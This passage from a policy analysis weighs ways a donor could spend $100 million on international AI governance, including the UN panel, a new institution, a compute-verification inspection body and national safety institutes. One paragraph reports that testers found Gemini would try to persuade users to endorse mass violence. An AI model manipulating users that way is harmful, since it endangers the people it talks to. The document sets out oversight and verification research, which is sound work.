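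Its main job would be to help any government writing AI laws. It would lend legislators lawyers, engineers and translators, write guidelines for testing models before release, and design a global system for licensing and registering AI models. It would also get standards bodies to work together, for instance on a watermark for AI-generated content, and coordinate research on problems such as climate change and public health. It would keep a record of what had worked to help design its successor.

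Only some of this is AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophes. Harris and Deb worry at least as much about discrimination, fake sexual images and election interference. A safety donor would probably fund the licensing and testing work and leave out much of the rest.

Harris and Deb put the cost in the "tens of millions" of dollars but give no budget. Salaries would come to between $41 million and $50 million over three years, assuming each of 55 staff costs $250,000 to $300,000 a year. Meetings would cost far less. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a project plan from a UN trust fund for digital policy, budgeted up to $264,263 to bring the 39 members of the UN's earlier advisory group to New York for two days. Four such meetings a year would cost about $3 million over three years. With offices and a modest computing budget, the total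 might be $60 million.

That total leaves out one of the proposed tasks, a worldwide version of a public computing service that the United States was planning for its researchers. A US government task force estimated that the national service alone would cost $2.6 billion over six years, so tens of millions of dollars would pay for the experts but not for the computers.

### What has changed since 2024

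Harris and Deb could write that no intergovernmental body had a role in governing AI. The UN has since created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Neither drafts laws, so legislators in many countries could still use help drafting them. But the UN now has less reason to take over a second group of AI experts.

It would also have to find the money. Salaries alone would cost $14 million to $17 million a year for an institution with 55 staff. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, the UN's budget advisory committee recommended against 10 proposed additions to the digital office.

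No funder appears to have taken up the proposal. The Omidyar Network, where Deb worked, has supported the UN's own AI work instead. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Canadian think tank that published the proposal, received $300,000 for a separate project on cooperation against global AI risks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative*.

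### Four ways to use $100 million

The donor could found an institution like this one, support the UN panel, make a matched pledge for a body that would verify limits on frontier AI, or support national institutes and civil society groups instead of international bodies. The costs below are rough assumptions.

| Use | Cost | Decision it depends on | Nearest precedent | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
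| Core support for the UN panel | $30 million over five years | The General Assembly renews the panel | Bloomberg's support for the climate secretariat | Governments ignore the reports |
| A new independent institution | $60 million over three years | Governments ask for its help, and someone takes over the cost | The rice institute that led to CGIAR | The money runs out before anyone takes over |
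| A matched pledge for a verification body | $10 million for preparation, and $90 million more if governments agree | The United States and China accept inspections | The nuclear fuel bank | No agreement, or one without real inspections |
| National institutes and civil society groups | $100 million over five years | Individual governments use the work | Bloomberg's tobacco programme | The gift replaces public money, or developers elsewhere carry on as before |

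The new institution would have little time to attract other donors. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations supported their rice institute for 11 years before other donors shared the cost, whereas Harris and Deb allow three. If the donor spent the remaining $40 million on the institution, it could run for about two more years.

### How much the UN panel could use

Donors can support the panel through the Digital Cooperation Fund. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that the fund had received $8.58 million by the end of 2025 for all its work, which includes open-source software and public digital services. The Gates Foundation was the largest donor, with $2 million, and the Omidyar Network had given $750,000. The fund still had $3.09 million to spend. A gift of $100 million would be nearly 12 times the total it had received.

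Japan and Spain, which the panel thanks for their support, don't appear in these accounts. They may have given later, by another route or in kind, so the accounts don't show the panel's full income.

A smaller gift of $6 million a year is more realistic. It could pay for twenty full-time staff at $250,000 each ($5 million) and leave $1 million for meetings and outside research. The panel has asked for help with the meetings. In June 2026 Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly that a gathering in Madrid had been "an unequivocal success" and asked governments to keep funding such events (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

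The AI panel's budget of $6 million a year would be close to what the trust fund of the UN climate panel (IPCC) spent in 2025, which was 6.9 million Swiss francs (roughly $8 million). But the fund received only 3.8 million francs in contributions that year and drew the rest from its reserves (IPCC, 2026). If governments don't fully fund a panel that has existed since 1988, the AI donor can't count on them to take over after five years.

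Donors have no seat on the committee that runs the Digital Cooperation Fund. Under the fund's *Terms of Reference* (2025), the UN's digital office chairs the committee, two other UN organisations vote, and the chair decides if they can't agree. The committee may spend unearmarked money on any of the fund's six subjects, so a donor who wants to fund the panel has to name it in the agreement. The fund charges 1% for administration, and the UN bodies in the 2023 project added another 7% for overheads. At those rates, a gift of $10 million would pay for about $9.25 million of work, somewhat more than at the UN's standard rate.

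A donor giving $6 million a year might supply most of the panel's budget. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave nearly a third of the money that one of the UN climate secretariat's funds received in the first eight months of 2026 ($12.05 million of $37 million), according to the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). But governments already accept the climate secretariat, while the AI panel is still earning their trust. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke warns that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance independence with political legitimacy.

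The panel's founding resolution asks the chairs of the May 2027 Dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into that year's review of the UN's digital agreement. The panel could prepare findings for governments to use there, though the resolution doesn't oblige them to adopt any rule.

The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) argues that even small sums helped earlier on, by keeping experts and officials engaged until the Assembly created the panel. This is the fund's own assessment, and governments had already committed to a panel in 2024.

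### What an "IAEA for AI" would have to check

An "IAEA for AI" usually means an international body with the power to inspect the most advanced AI projects. OpenAI's leaders proposed one in May 2023, and António Guterres backed the idea of an AI watchdog weeks later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set standards for advanced models and possibly monitor compliance. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an agency in 2024 and did not recommend one at that stage, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

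Nuclear inspectors start from a country's declaration of its nuclear material. They count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples to find out whether any has gone missing. To do something similar for AI, inspectors would need:

- a limit they can measure, such as a ban on training a model with more than a set amount of computing unless it has passed safety tests
- a register of who owns large numbers of AI chips and where the chips are
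- a way to tell what the chips have been doing without seeing a company's secrets
- a way to find data centres that nobody has declared
- a government or council that will act when they report a violation.

Chips are the most promising place to start, because only a few companies make the advanced ones and large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a kind of fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show how it had trained the model to inspectors, who would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. No treaty uses this method yet.

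Uranium is in some ways easier to control than AI. Inspectors can weigh it, and the enrichment level needed for a bomb doesn't change from year to year. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a limit on computing would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to cover models of the same ability. Anyone who stole a finished model could also copy it.

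The comparison with the IAEA also understates the political difficulty. The United States and China are recognised nuclear powers, so they accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Limits on frontier AI would require them to open the projects they care about most to inspection, and some of those may be military. The UN's AI panel could not take on this inspection role without a new mandate, because its founding resolution restricts it to non-military AI.

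Chemical weapons inspectors are a better model, since both countries let them into commercial chemical plants. Their organisation spends roughly €80 million a year. The donor's $90 million would fund a body of that size for about a year, or about three years if governments added $2 for every $1 from the donor. After that, members would have to pay dues.

### Supporting national institutes and civil society groups

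The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute already test frontier models with the agreement of the companies that make them. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. All three need outside experts to carry out their basic duties, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

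Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, made five grants in that period, totaling about $1.16 million. The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI to test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

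This was a governance outcome in a single company, without a new law or an international body. But Founders Pledge has an interest in making its grantees look good, and its money paid for FAR.AI's next tests, not the ones that changed Gemini. Google might also have found the problem on its own.

Another grant, of $63,000, went to a coalition that has developed a common format for test results, and the American centre has adopted that format. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes a network of national safety institutes that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Work done for one institute could spread to others through this network.

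A donor would find it hard to spend $100 million this way quickly. The five grants averaged $233,000, and at that size the donor would need to make about 430. Even over five years, the donor would be spending almost nine times as fast as Founders Pledge did.

National rules also have limited reach, because a company can leave a market whose rules it dislikes, although that is expensive. Harris and Deb recall that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to withdraw from Europe over the EU's AI law and then backed down. Institutes can also lose support at home. Founders Pledge thinks political backing for the British institute has weakened, and it gave a think tank $100,000 for polling and media work to defend the institute.

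### Multiplying the odds

The five levels of success allow a rough comparison of these uses. The percentages in the table are assumptions chosen to show the method. Each is the chance that a gift reaches a level if it has reached the one before. "Governance outcome" counts only changes that would not have happened without the gift, and "lower risk" means cutting the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least a twentieth.

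| Use | Acceptance | Operation | Output | Governance outcome | Lower risk | All five | All five, per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 90% | 80% | 90% | 5% | 10% | 0.32% | 0.11% |
| New institution | 100% | 80% | 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| Verification pledge | 5% | 70% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| National institutes and civil society | 95% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 1.44% | 0.14% |

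For the UN panel, the calculation is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0032, or 0.32%.

Dividing by the cost makes the uses comparable. The panel would cost $30 million, so each $10 million buys a chance of about 0.11%.

The verification pledge has an expected cost of $10 million for preparation plus 5% of $90 million, or $14.5 million. The 5% is the assumed chance that the United States and China accept inspections. The figure for a governance outcome is only 20% because two governments that had agreed to inspections would probably pay for them without the donor. The 50% in the next column is high because verified limits would apply directly to the most dangerous models.

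On these numbers, the pledge comes first, slightly ahead of national institutes and civil society groups. The new institution comes last. It would need about an 18% chance of a governance outcome, instead of 5%, to match the national grants.

The order doesn't depend much on how well the organisations are run. If operation and output rise to 100% for all four uses, the order stays the same. What matters most is the chance that governments consent to inspections:

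- At 2%, the pledge falls to third place, with 0.08% per $10 million.
- At about 4%, it ties with the national grants.
- At 10%, it is far ahead, with 0.26%.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is closer to 2% or 10%. The chance that governments act on the UN panel's reports is nearly as important, because doubling it from 5% to 10% would put the panel first. A donor using different assumptions could easily get a different ranking, but it would probably also depend on what governments decide.

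The calculation favors the pledge by leaving out the cost of holding $90 million in reserve while the donor waits. If AI develops quickly, a grant postponed for five years may come too late.

### Money or consent

A sceptic could say that no gift will get inspectors access if Washington and Beijing don't want an inspection body, and that they could easily pay for one themselves if they did. The American share of the UN's regular budget alone is more than eight times the $90 million pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise expects strategic rivalry to constrain the creation of international AI institutions.

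Much of the history supports the sceptic. Turner's $34 million and the Kigali fund arrived when governments were already close to a deal. C2G spent seven years briefing officials about altering the climate, and powerful governments still blocked both resolutions.

Not everyone agrees that political will is the main obstacle. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that people still lack the analytical foundations to think rigorously about the subject, and that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. It proposes an independent research institution with a long time horizon and cites the RAND Corporation's role in nuclear strategy. This is partly right, because governments can't consent to a limit that nobody has defined, but better analysis wouldn't remove the rivalry.

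The best reply to the sceptic is that politics can change faster than engineers can develop inspection methods. Harris and Deb make this argument for their licensing system, which experts would design and test before any country required it. Free DNA screening software was similarly ready before the US rule.

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used private money to put seismometers near the Soviet Union's main test site in Kazakhstan. The project needed the Soviet government's consent, but it showed that American scientists could monitor from inside the country when the two governments had no such arrangement. Government scientists had also been working on a global monitoring network since 1976. When countries signed a complete test ban in 1996, they already had a tested way to verify it.

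The test ban has never come into force, which also supports the sceptic's case. The United States and China signed it but have not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, so the preparation was useful without full consent, though it couldn't replace that consent.

AI inspection methods might become outdated faster than seismometers. A method designed for today's chips could be useless in five years, so the donor would have to pay for updates. Still, preparation costs far less than running an institution. It can also help a national regulator check what a company has told it, a benefit the table leaves out.

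The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger against opening a large inspection body now than against spending $10 million to prepare for one. That sum would pay ten engineers $300,000 a year for three years and leave $1 million for equipment. They could run a trial inspection at a data centre whose owner volunteers, to test whether outsiders can check a training run without seeing the model's weights.
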